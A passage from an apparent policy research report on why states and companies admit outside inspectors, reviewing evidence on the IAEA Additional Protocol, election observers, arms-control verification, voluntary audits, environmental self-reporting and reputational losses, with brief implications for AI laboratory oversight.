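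A state with comprehensive safeguards must accept all of these measures or none, so all such states that adopt the Protocol grant the same depth of access on paper. This makes the Protocol unusually useful for comparison.

At 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with a Protocol in force, 138 of which had comprehensive safeguards. The total had been 106 in March 2011, according to NTI, and 136 at the start of 2021. The number of new adopters therefore fell from about three a year before 2021 to fewer than two a year afterwards, partly because fewer states were left to adopt. If about 190 states could adopt the Protocol, roughly 4.5% of the remaining ones did so each year before 2021 and 3.6% afterwards. That rate fell by about a fifth, while the number of new adopters per year fell by about two fifths.

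The IAEA can reduce routine checks in an adopting state once it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion if it finds no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. It did so for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in 2024.

Rockwood, who had helped to draft the model agreement at the IAEA, surveyed 20 states that had adopted the Protocol and Euratom, which runs the EU's own nuclear inspections. Almost all reported fewer IAEA visits afterwards. They also said that they controlled their nuclear material better and that other countries had more confidence in their intentions. They had to change laws, find money and staff, and train people at plants and research institutes, with most of the work coming early, but they thought the benefits outweighed the trouble. However, all of them had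 chosen to adopt the Protocol, and the survey would have missed states that stayed out because they expected the trouble to outweigh the benefits.

States that adopt the Protocol don't always have a clean record. In August 2004, months after its Protocol took effect, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium four years earlier. The government said it hadn't known about the experiments, so before joining it may honestly have far overestimated its chance of a clean finding. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council, which limited the damage from the finding.

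### Who stays out

The IAEA's figures for the end of 2024 imply that 45 states with comprehensive safeguards had no Protocol in force. Most of them have little or no nuclear material. Such a state would gain almost nothing by adopting the Protocol but would have to pass laws and fill in forms, so it may never get round to it.

Most states with large nuclear programmes adopt the Additional Protocol, as NTI observed in 2011. But the Carnegie Endowment (2012) counted about half a dozen states with nuclear assets that opposed it, and warned that some might not sign without a change of leadership.

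Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it let inspectors into its enrichment plant but hid parts of the centrifuges behind screens, saying it wanted to protect its technology. It also objects to taking on further duties while the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons. Like Brazil, Argentina has not joined the Additional Protocol. The two countries have inspected each other through a joint agency since 1991, and in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to accept that arrangement in place of the Protocol when its members sell enrichment technology. Both countries therefore lose less by refusing the Protocol than another buyer would.

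Egypt says it won't accept more inspection while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia plans to develop nuclear power, and its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would build a bomb if Iran did. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed the agency for years after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Assad fell in December 2024, and the following June the new government agreed to let inspectors visit suspected former nuclear sites. That fits the Carnegie Endowment's remark about leadership, though agreeing to some visits is a smaller step than adopting the Protocol.

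These public explanations may not be the real ones. Brazil's screens could have protected a lawful secret, but they would also have hidden any equipment bought in breach of export rules.

Supporters of the Protocol try to make staying out more embarrassing. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023), 19 of the states it surveyed, including Indonesia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, consider the Protocol "an integral part" of safeguards. If that view prevailed, refusing would look like failing to meet a common standard. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2010 review conference, however, called adoption a sovereign decision, which makes refusal easier to defend.

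The code "no Protocol" covers both a Pacific island that is merely behind on the paperwork and a state that is shielding centrifuges from inspection. A study that groups them together may find that poverty and remoteness predict refusal, yet show very little about states that have something to inspect.

### What predicts adoption

No published study seems to have used several predictors together to estimate which eligible states adopt the Protocol and when. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), the political scientist Nicholas Miller observes more broadly that researchers have repeatedly tested whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of weapons, but know much less about how states come to join the regime's various parts.

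The closest evidence comes from Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who studies why some members of the treaty accept further commitments and others don't. According to the Belfer Center's *The Hegemon's Toolkit*, she built a dataset of non-proliferation commitments and found a significant relationship between commitment and affiliation with the American-led order. Chance would rarely produce a significant relationship, but the relationship may still be small. Her measure also covers more than inspection, because a state can add to its commitments without opening another building to inspectors.

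According to Gibbons's book, states that share many interests and values with the United States tend to join quickly after ordinary diplomacy. States with weaker ties need inducements or a personal appeal from the White House, and hostile states face threats, which often fail. American officials promoted the Additional Protocol successfully in Japan and Indonesia but not in Egypt, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*.

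Miller thinks that Gibbons underestimates coercion. When Japan was deciding whether to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, the United States and Canada implied that its nuclear supplies were at risk. A friendly government may take even a polite American request as a threat to the relationship. Michal Onderco, another reviewer in Craig and colleagues, praises the research but notes that it relies mainly on American archives. These are better evidence of what the United States offered than of why Japan or Indonesia accepted.

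Two statistical studies of related treaties offer limited evidence. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li examined when 109 eligible states ratified treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region. States that expected future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, while states involved in military conflicts, or with the resources for a nuclear programme, were less likely to. Members of these treaties ask the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against them, so joining offers some protection to a state that fears one of those powers, but a state that might want its own bomb gives up more by joining.

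Karlas, in *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, applies survival analysis, the method that produces hazard ratios, to ratifications of five major treaties between 1963 and 2018. He criticises earlier work for looking only at the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that neither ties to a superpower nor military rivalries explain ratification well. His model predicts that states will delay if they have or want a weapon, and will ratify sooner if they have an ally that backs the treaty, favour multilateral cooperation, or are in a region where many others have ratified. It also predicts that insecure surroundings speed ratification, whereas Fuhrmann and Li found that military conflict slows it. Both could be right if danger makes a state want its neighbours disarmed and also makes it want weapons of its own.

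A state can join a weapons treaty without admitting inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no routine inspections. Even when joining does mean admitting inspectors, most of the predictors of joining fit more than one motive.

| Predictor | As a material motive | As a reputational motive | As concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ties to the United States | Fear of losing fuel, arms or aid | Wish to be seen as a reliable ally | Less worry about what American intelligence might learn |
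| Having or wanting the weapon (Karlas) | The weapon is worth more than the treaty offers | A bad finding would confirm suspicions | A programme to hide |
| Many ratifications nearby (Karlas) | Neighbours' restraint in return | Refusing looks odd | Rivals are equally exposed |
| Nuclear resources (Fuhrmann and Li) | A valuable option to give up | More suspicion if it refuses | More lawful secrets on more sites |

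Researchers could separate some of these motives by looking for one that changed at a known date. For instance, Australia made the Protocol a condition of uranium sales in 2005, and the IAEA publishes the date on which each state adopted it. But Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, which included Australia's main customers without nuclear weapons, had all adopted it by then. They can't have been responding to the new condition unless they anticipated it.

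### Joining when the treaty seems to work

A state that promises not to acquire nuclear weapons wants its rivals to do the same, and inspection gives it some assurance that they have. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues that this explains which states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and when, better than American pressure does. He tests the idea on data about the treaty's membership and examines how Australia and Switzerland decided to ratify. He treats the number of members, the strength of verification, the effectiveness of enforcement and a record of cooperation as signs that the regime works. States become more willing to join as these improve.

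Stronger inspections can make states more willing to join an international agreement, contrary to the common view that stricter terms mean fewer members. Suppose that a state loses 30 by joining and gains 50 if its rival shows restraint. If inspections are weak and the state sees a 55% chance that the rival will keep its word, joining is worth 27.5 − 30 = −2.5. Stronger inspections raise that chance to 75%, but they also intrude more on the state itself, which raises its loss to 35. Joining is now worth 37.5 − 35 = +2.5, so the state accepts deeper inspection of itself in return for the same inspection of its rival.

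A rival's restraint belongs under M in the decision rule, and it is a benefit no supplier or insurer can offer. It also helps explain two of the holdouts. Egypt can't get Israel's restraint by accepting more inspection, and Brazil and Argentina already inspect each other.

Some of these signs hardly differ between states, which weakens the statistical test. The number of treaty members, for example, is the same for every state in a given year. Its effect can only be estimated from changes over time, and many other things changed over the same decades, including the end of the Cold War and the strength of American pressure. A growing membership can also persuade a state to join because refusing has become embarrassing, which would be a reputational motive. The Australian and Swiss archives help because they show what officials worried about at the time, but two wealthy democracies may not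 be typical.

A state's decision to join a treaty is separate from its decision to obey it. Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, long before its secret weapons programme, so a study of joining would record it as an early success. Kaplow (2014) tested a related idea about obeying, that members use an institution's track record to predict how well it will perform. A government that sees others cheat without consequences has less reason to keep its own promise.

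### Election observers as a test of signalling

The best-developed test of whether governments admit outsiders to look good comes from research on elections. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde studied which governments invited foreign observers between 1960 and 2006. Observers were rare at the start of this period, but by the end they attended about four in five national elections.

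Hyde argues that the first governments to invite election observers were trying to prove that they were becoming democratic. Foreign aid, trade and membership of international clubs increasingly depended on democracy, so these governments could gain from inviting observers. Established democracies mostly didn't invite them, because nobody doubted that they were democratic. Once honest reformers were inviting observers, a government that refused looked as if it planned to cheat, so governments that did plan to cheat began inviting them too.

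The decision rule can reproduce this pattern. With the values in the report's first example, accepting inspection is worth 120p − 97 to a host, where p is the host's estimate of its chance of a clean report. A government that puts that chance at only 40% expects to lose 49 by inviting observers. It refuses as long as it would lose less than that by refusing, and invites them once it would lose more. It can also raise p by moving the fraud from polling stations to voter lists or to the months before the vote.

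A government's decision to invite observers is informative only if observers make cheating riskier or harder, and Hyde has evidence that they do. In *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007), she studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where the assignment of observers to polling stations was close to random. In the first round, the incumbent's share of the vote was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited. Observers' reports can also damage a government. Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, allowed observers led by Jimmy Carter into the 1989 election, and Carter said publicly that the government was stealing it.

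Some governments reduce the risk of admitting election observers by choosing which ones to invite. Judith Kelley found in *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) that monitoring organisations vary in quality and sometimes endorse flawed elections for political reasons. A government can invite several and quote the most favourable report. It has no such choice with nuclear inspectors, because only the IAEA carries out the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards.

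With elections, as with weapons sites, outsiders can't tell an honest government from a dishonest one, and admitting observers is one way to persuade them. But an election is a public event on a known date, and a government has few legitimate secrets in a polling station that could help a military enemy. Concealment in Hyde's data is therefore mostly concealment of wrongdoing, whereas a state that refuses nuclear inspectors may be protecting its defences. Her findings are better evidence about g, b and r than about s.

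The order of adoption also differs from Hyde's account, in which governments under suspicion had most reason to invite observers and trusted ones could do without them. Australia, which few people suspected of building a bomb, was the first country to bring the Additional Protocol into force, in December 1997. Sweden had volunteered to try out some of the protocol's measures. Such countries had little need to prove their innocence. They had more reason to set a standard that would put pressure on others, and they could do so easily because they had few secrets that inspectors might expose.

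### Whom states let in

States also choose who inspects them. *Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), from a small project at Uppsala University, classifies by operator 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two parties, the parties ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, the parties ran 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty ran 26%, and an existing outside body ran 21%.

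Institutional inspectors also handled 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, in which one party demands a check because it suspects another of cheating. They ran only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. If each challenge inspection belongs to a separate mechanism, 43% of the institutional mechanisms included one, against 5% of those run by the parties. The odds ratio is about 14, but it is based on only 13 challenge inspections.

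Institutional inspectors tended to get access to wider areas, while parties inspecting each other tended to examine particular items closely. States would prefer this arrangement if they feared what a rival's inspectors might see while walking around, as Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests. But the subject of the agreement could also explain the pattern, because a treaty that limits missiles needs inspectors to count missiles, whoever they work for.

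The project came out of an online research sprint in April 2026. Its 99 mechanisms belong to only 31 agreements, so they are far from independent. Chennery and colleagues call the number of parties the "dominant" predictor of who inspects, but they present simple counts that don't adjust for the weapon, the period or the rivalry involved. The counts also leave out every negotiation that failed because a state wouldn't accept inspectors. They show what access states agreed to, but are not direct evidence of why states agreed to it.

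Chennery and colleagues recommend that near-term AI agreements prioritise oversight of a laboratory by one government, with an international inspectorate to follow later. The bilateral treaties are an imperfect precedent for this kind of oversight because in nearly all of them the two sides inspected each other. Each side gained access to the other's sites in return for opening its own, whereas an AI laboratory has no inspectors to send to the government.

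## Which companies admit outsiders: the statistical evidence

A state that opens its sites to inspection can often ask to inspect a rival's in return. Companies seldom get that offer, so they need another reason to let outsiders in. Researchers have looked for that reason in large samples of factories and firms. Most of these samples come from pollution control and accounting, because companies in the most dangerous industries rarely have a choice, and researchers can't infer a company's motives from an inspection it had to accept. In the nine auditing regimes that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify and accidents could hurt many people outside the company.

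The choices in these studies also differ in how much access they give outsiders. A company that seeks a certificate or an audit lets an outsider read its documents and question its staff, but one that reports its own violation or joins a safety programme with no outside checks admits nobody. Results about self-reporting and such programmes are therefore only indirect evidence about who would accept an inspection.

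### Factories that seek a certificate

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. To get a certificate, a factory must set environmental goals, train its staff, assign responsibilities and review its own work, and an outside auditor must confirm that it does these things. The auditor does not judge how much the factory pollutes.

In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) followed 7,899 American factories from the mid-1990s, when certification began, until 2002. About 7% became certified. King and colleagues expected a factory to seek certification when its customers couldn't easily see how it was run. For each factory, they calculated the distance to the nearest possible buyer and the share of its industry's output that was exported. They estimated how each characteristic changed the probability of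 certification, holding the others fixed.

In every version of the analysis, factories with more distant buyers were more likely to certify. The result for foreign buyers weakened when King and colleagues followed the factories year by year and accounted for how common certificates already were in each industry.

Distance from buyers and an industry's foreign sales both had small effects. The coefficients in one of the models imply that a factory with a 7% chance of certifying would have about a 9% chance if its nearest buyer were ten times as far away, and about an 8% chance if its industry's foreign sales were one standard deviation higher. If it supplied carmakers, its chance would rise to about 27%. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had announced that they would favour certified suppliers, which gave those factories a material reason to accept an auditor. The distance effect may be larger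 than estimated because the researchers knew where possible buyers were, but not who the actual customers were.

Strict regulation predicted which factories had an environmental management system, but not which ones had it certified. King and colleagues suggest that regulators could see the system for themselves and didn't need a certificate. Carmakers couldn't see their suppliers' systems. Those suppliers were no more likely than other factories to have a system, but they were much more likely to have one certified.

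Factories that chose to be certified polluted somewhat more than others of similar size in the same industry. We would expect the opposite if companies volunteered because they were confident of looking good. Customers may have pressed the worst polluters hardest to show that they were improving. A heavily polluting factory could also have a high chance of passing the audit, because the auditor checked its procedures rather than how much it polluted.

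Companies facing the same outside pressure may choose differently because their departments listen to different people. Delmas and Toffel (2008) argue that marketing departments hear from customers and so favour ISO 14001, while legal departments hear from regulators and favour government programmes. They found support for this in a survey of factories.

### Companies that keep an audit

A financial audit goes deeper than an ISO audit because the auditor checks the company's figures as well as its procedures. From 2004, a British private company could drop its audit if it met two of three conditions: sales of at most £5.6 million, assets of at most £2.8 million, and at most 50 employees.

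Lennox and Pittman studied 5,139 small companies. In the first year, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it, as Lennox explains in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for Singapore's institute of accountants (ISCA). Credit ratings rose for the companies that kept the audit and fell for those that dropped it. The improvement remained after adjusting for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. The companies that dropped the audit also lost the outside check, so their lower ratings may partly reflect less reliable accounts.

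In the last compulsory year, the companies that later dropped their audits paid an average of £4,270 for them, against £5,680 for the others. The difference remained after adjusting for company size and audit firm. Lennox infers that the reluctant companies had been keeping the cost down, apparently by buying as little auditing as they could while the law required it.

The better ratings don't prove that companies kept their audits to get them. Earlier research suggested that managers of small British companies saw no connection between an audit and their company's credit score. If so, a better score can't have been their reason for keeping the audit.

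Dedman, Kausar and Lennox (2013), in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*, looked more directly at who keeps an audit. They followed 6,274 newly exempt British companies for three years. Companies were more likely to keep the audit if they wanted to raise capital, were riskier, or had more scope for conflict between their managers and the people who financed them. These companies had the most to gain from reassuring a lender or investor. Companies that bought other services from their auditor were also more likely to keep the audit. The audit may have been cheaper from a firm that already knew the business, though some companies may also have expected that firm to be lenient.

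More companies dropped the audit over time, so some of the 67% that kept it at first probably did so out of habit. The two British studies are also not independent, since Lennox worked on both and both examine the same reform. But Dedman and colleagues cite similar results from other countries. In 1926, before American law required public companies to have audits, 79% of sampled companies on the New York Stock Exchange had one, as did 48% of those traded elsewhere. The audited companies had more debt. Debt also predicted voluntary audits among 186 private Australian companies, but size did not.

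### Companies that report their own violations

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has cut fines under its Audit Policy for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities reported their own violations. A facility was more likely to report itself if the government had recently inspected it, taken enforcement action against it or singled it out for extra scrutiny. Invented numbers can illustrate the motive. Suppose a facility would lose 100 if inspectors found a violation, but 25 if it confessed. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, it expects to lose 10 by staying silent, so it stays silent. If an inspection raises its estimate to 30%, it expects to lose 30 by staying silent, so it confesses.

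Stafford (2006), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, also found that hazardous-waste facilities with frequent inspections were more likely to report themselves. Inspectors were then less likely to visit those that did. So a company may report itself partly to keep inspectors away, which makes self-reporting poor evidence that it welcomes them.

Stafford found that facilities with good records gained less from reporting their own violations than those with poor records. Toffel found otherwise in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008). Facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental toxic releases and less scrutiny from regulators on average, but only those with clean records showed these effects. Toffel's findings suggest that regulators were rewarding the companies that deserved it, while Stafford's suggest that the companies with the most to hide may have had the most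 to gain from reporting themselves.

Stretesky's *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006) found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased self-reporting. Stretesky compared all 551 companies that self-reported a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that the authorities had caught. The choice of comparison group may explain the result. Inspections are one of the main ways to catch violators, so the companies in that group had probably faced more of them than usual. That would make it hard to see any effect of inspections on self-reporting.

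Enforcement can even discourage companies from confessing. *Coming Forward* (Pfarrer and colleagues, 2008) examined more than 2,500 American public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected misleading earnings figures. Companies were more likely to do so under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal sanctions. The EPA promises lower penalties for companies that confess, whereas the financial regulator offered only informal leniency, and a corrected account can help shareholders sue. Without a promised reduction, tougher penalties make confessing worse for a company as well as being caught.

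Some American states shield companies from penalties if they report their own violations, and some let companies keep their internal environmental audits out of court. *Turning Themselves In* (Short and Toffel, 2005), an earlier version of their study, found some evidence that protection from penalties encouraged self-reporting, but none that secrecy for audits did. This suggests that companies feared penalties more than exposure of their audits. But state laws that keep audits secret offer limited protection in federal court, so companies that feared exposure might not have relied on them.

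### Responsible Care before anyone checked

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies faced public anger and the threat of stricter laws. Canada's chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. The association's members had to promise to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and talking to their neighbours. They assessed their own progress, which no outsider had to check, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

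King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied which companies joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and how their pollution changed afterwards. They followed more than 3,000 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic waste with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Members tended to be larger companies and to pollute more than comparable non-members. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

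The decision rule helps explain this. A company doesn't risk a bad finding by joining a programme that doesn't check its members. If the reputational benefit is worth 5 and the fees and paperwork cost 2, the company gains 3 whether its plants are clean or dirty. Companies with bad records may gain the most, since they have more suspicion to dispel. Outsiders who understood this would give no credit for membership, but many didn't understand it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others before Responsible Care began, and that this effect shrank afterwards. Investors seem to have given the industry some credit even though its members were not cleaning up any faster.

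Later researchers tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined it. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) predicted each plant's membership from the characteristics of its owner's other plants. They reasoned that those characteristics would influence whether the owner joined but would not otherwise affect the plant's own pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001. Their reasoning fails if, say, a careless head office affects pollution at all its plants.

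In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists used a similar method to study accidents and got a quite different result. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of nearly 70%. A company has its own reasons to prevent explosions, which kill its workers and stop production. It has less reason to cut pollution, because it pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours. Sharing advice may have been enough to improve safety when members already wanted to improve it.

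The critics' obvious remedy was outside inspection. In the early 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, with the first round due by the end of 2007. Members now had to give auditors access, though they still chose and paid them. Vidovic, Delmas and Khanna later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, before and after the change, and found no evidence that certification had reduced members' emissions. The auditors, like those for ISO 14001, checked procedures rather than how much the plants polluted.

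The threat of expulsion may matter more than the auditor's visit. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four American trade associations' programmes and found that those without real sanctions tended to attract more polluting companies, while one that punished members for breaking its rules did not. The comparison is limited by the small number of programmes and the differences between their industries. Knowing which companies left the chemical association when certification became compulsory would also help, because the decision rule predicts that the doubtful ones would leave first.

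A programme without outside checks can also reduce demand for outside certification. In the study of ISO 14001, King and colleagues found that Responsible Care members were more likely than others to have an environmental management system, but not more likely to have it certified. Factories were also less likely to certify if many others in their industry belonged to Responsible Care. For a factory with a 7% chance of certifying, a rise of 12 percentage points in its industry's membership would lower that chance to about 5%. King and colleagues suggest that Responsible Care partly took the place of the certificate. If so, some companies used Responsible Care, which had no outside checks, to avoid paying for certification.

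### Evidence from more dangerous work

Since 1982, America's workplace safety regulator has let sites with good safety records invite a team from the regulator to examine them for several days. A site can prepare for this visit. If it passes, the regulator removes it from the list for routine inspections, whose timing the site can't choose, but still investigates complaints and serious accidents.

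The US Government Accountability Office (2009) found that the Voluntary Protection Programs, run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and that OSHA had let some sites stay in after fatal accidents. We learn little from comparing members with other workplaces, because sites needed below-average injury rates to get in. Those rates also come from employers' own records, so a company could improve its chances of admission by recording fewer injuries.

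Nuclear peer review is much closer to the evaluation of dangerous AI, but every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, the industry's inspection body, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Researchers can study how the plants perform, but not which operators would have refused.

Software companies can choose whether to admit outsiders, and many now run bug bounties, which pay outside hackers for reporting security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the schemes for two web browsers over three years. Google's Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 reports, and Mozilla's Firefox about $570,000 for 190. Outsiders found roughly a quarter of the flaws that each browser's makers fixed and announced. The cost of both schemes compared well with that of employing more security researchers, which supports the idea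 that companies admit outsiders for their expertise. But Google and Mozilla had already decided to invite hackers, so the figures don't show why other companies refuse. Bug bounties also give outsiders little new access when the software is already public.

No comparable study of AI developers seems to exist, even from 2025 or 2026. There are too few leading developers for this kind of statistical analysis, and a researcher would struggle even to record how much access each had granted. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who share non-public information with assessors usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

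### What the data leave out

Concealment is the hardest motive to measure, because a company that hides something successfully leaves no record of it. Suppose companies commit 1,000 serious violations. They report 20 themselves, inspectors find another 80, and nobody learns of the other 900. A researcher who sees only the 100 known violations might conclude that companies report a fifth of their violations, when they actually report 2%. If staff cuts at the regulator then reduce the number inspectors find to 40, the apparent rate rises to a third, though companies still report only 2%.

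The violations companies report also differ from the ones they hide. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared cases under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found itself. The self-reported violations were mostly minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than pollution. A company may decide not to look for more serious violations, because an internal search creates evidence that a regulator or an unhappy employee could use against it. Short and Toffel warn that a company might also report small violations and win public praise while hiding serious ones.

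The studies of ISO 14001 and Responsible Care rely on pollution figures that the factories reported to the government themselves. If certified factories measured their waste more carefully or reported it more honestly than others, they would look dirtier by comparison. This could explain part of the surprising finding that dirtier factories volunteer, though nobody can tell how much.

Lawful secrets are even harder to detect. A factory that avoids an auditor to protect a manufacturing process looks the same in the data as one that never thought about certification or couldn't afford it. None of the studies measures how valuable a company's secrets are. They therefore provide little evidence of how often companies refuse audits for fear of leaks, but that doesn't mean such refusals are rare.

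Researchers could learn more from checks that companies can't avoid. If a regulator inspected a random sample of both the companies that volunteered for outside evaluation and those that refused, the difference in violations would show how much the refusers had been hiding. The rechecks in the Gujarat experiment were similar, but every factory there had to accept an auditor.

Size is also hard to interpret as a predictor. Larger factories or companies were more likely to obtain an ISO 14001 certificate, report their own violations and join Responsible Care. But a large company is more visible, can spread the cost over more sales and often has staff who handle inspections, so this pattern is consistent with several motives. The table therefore gives the strongest or clearest predictor other than size.

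| Study | Setting | What the company chose | Main predictor | Motive supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | 7,899 US factories | Outside audit of procedures (ISO 14001) | Supplying carmakers; distant buyers much less so | Material benefit |
| Dedman and colleagues | 6,274 British private companies | Full outside audit of accounts | Need for capital, risk, conflicts between managers and financiers | Material benefit |
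| Lennox and Pittman | 5,139 British private companies | Full outside audit of accounts | Higher audit fees when audits were compulsory; better ratings followed | Reputational gain, if managers expected it |
| Short and Toffel | US facilities under EPA rules | Self-reporting, no outsider admitted | Recent inspection or enforcement | Avoiding penalties |
| Stafford | US hazardous-waste facilities | Self-reporting, no outsider admitted | Frequent inspections | Avoiding penalties and later inspections |
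| *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* | 1,102 US companies | Self-reporting, no outsider admitted | None; inspections had no visible effect | Unclear |
| Pfarrer and colleagues | Over 2,500 US public companies | Correcting past earnings, no outsider admitted | Pressure from others in the industry | Reputation and legitimacy |
| King and Lenox | Over 3,000 US chemical plants | Joining Responsible Care before outside checks | More pollution than similar plants | Reputational gain without inspection |

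## How reputational stakes differ between companies and states

A factory owner who seeks a certificate usually wants to reassure buyers, while a government that admits nuclear inspectors usually wants to reassure other governments. Buyers and governments can respond in very different ways if they are not reassured.

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges it | Customers, investors, staff, regulators | Rival states, allies, voters |
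| Can they go elsewhere? | Usually | Seldom |
| How soon does a loss arrive? | Share prices fall within days | Sanctions can take years, though an attack may come without warning |
| Can anyone compel it? | Yes, its own government | Rarely, short of war |
| Can it fail outright? | Yes | Almost never, though its rulers can |

Customers who distrust a company can buy from a competitor without having proof or coordinating with each other. Switching is harder when the company has few rivals, as may happen with the most capable AI models. A state that distrusts its neighbour can't move away, so it has to negotiate, press for sanctions, arm itself or attack. Most of these responses work better with allies, and allies usually want evidence.

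Sanctions also take time. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. A ruler who worries about surviving the next year may give little weight to a loss four years away.

A company's government can fine it, close it or order it to admit inspectors, so the government can make the cost of refusing (r in the decision rule) as high as it chooses. Nobody has that authority over a state. The Security Council can order a state to accept inspection, but any of the five permanent members can block the order. The Council gave Iraq such an order in 1991, just after Iraq had lost a war.

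Companies can go bankrupt, but states almost never disappear, even when their rulers lose power. Saddam Hussein was overthrown in the 2003 invasion and later executed, while Iraq survived. A ruler may therefore refuse an inspection that would benefit the country, because the ruler's own risk is so much greater than the country's.

No published study seems to code material, reputational and concealment motives for companies and states together, so the comparison rests on separate literatures that measure different things. Economists can estimate a company's loss from a scandal by looking at its share price when the news breaks. States have no share price, and although lenders may charge a government more after a scandal, their rates also reflect the expected cost of sanctions or war. Researchers mostly study states through the treaties they join and the records their officials leave. This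 evidence can show that reputation mattered to a decision, but can't measure how much.

### What a scandal costs a company

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines the 585 companies against which American authorities began enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out.

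Part of that fall only corrects an overvaluation. In an example from Karpoff and colleagues, a company worth $150 inflates its assets until investors value it at $165. When the truth emerges, the first $15 of the fall returns the price to $150. Another part reflects the fines and lawsuits that investors expect. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted both parts and treated the remainder as lost reputation, which leads customers, lenders and suppliers to offer the company worse terms in future. They had enough data to do this for 384 companies.

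| Reason for the fall in value | Total, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Lost reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% |

Among 384 companies that faced enforcement, lost reputation cost about 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties. A company that looked only at likely fines and lawsuits would badly underestimate the loss from a bad finding (b). The loss was larger for companies that depend on promises no contract fully covers, such as a manufacturer whose customers expect spare parts years later. The estimate may be too low, because 190 of the companies failed or left the stock exchange during enforcement, and researchers can't observe what shareholders lost after trading stopped.

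This remainder contains everything the researchers didn't subtract, including managers' time spent on the investigation, the cost of new controls, and any discovery that the business was worse than its corrected accounts suggested. But the result doesn't depend on a precise correction. If the true correction were twice as large as estimated, the figure for lost reputation would fall to about $64 billion, still nearly five times the legal penalties.

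Timing also makes reputational losses hard to measure. American investigations produce several announcements over several years, with rumours in between, so researchers have to add up many separate share price movements. British regulators used to announce a case only when they had finished it, and named the penalty at the same time. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used these announcements from 2001 to early 2011 and found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines. They suggest that a large study of American lawsuits found smaller losses because it included less serious cases.

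All of these companies faced an enforcement action or a lawsuit. A company that invites an evaluator, publishes any fault found and fixes it might lose much less, since it hasn't deceived anyone. The figures are therefore better evidence of what companies lose when their concealment is exposed than of what an honest company risks by granting access.

### When the victims are strangers

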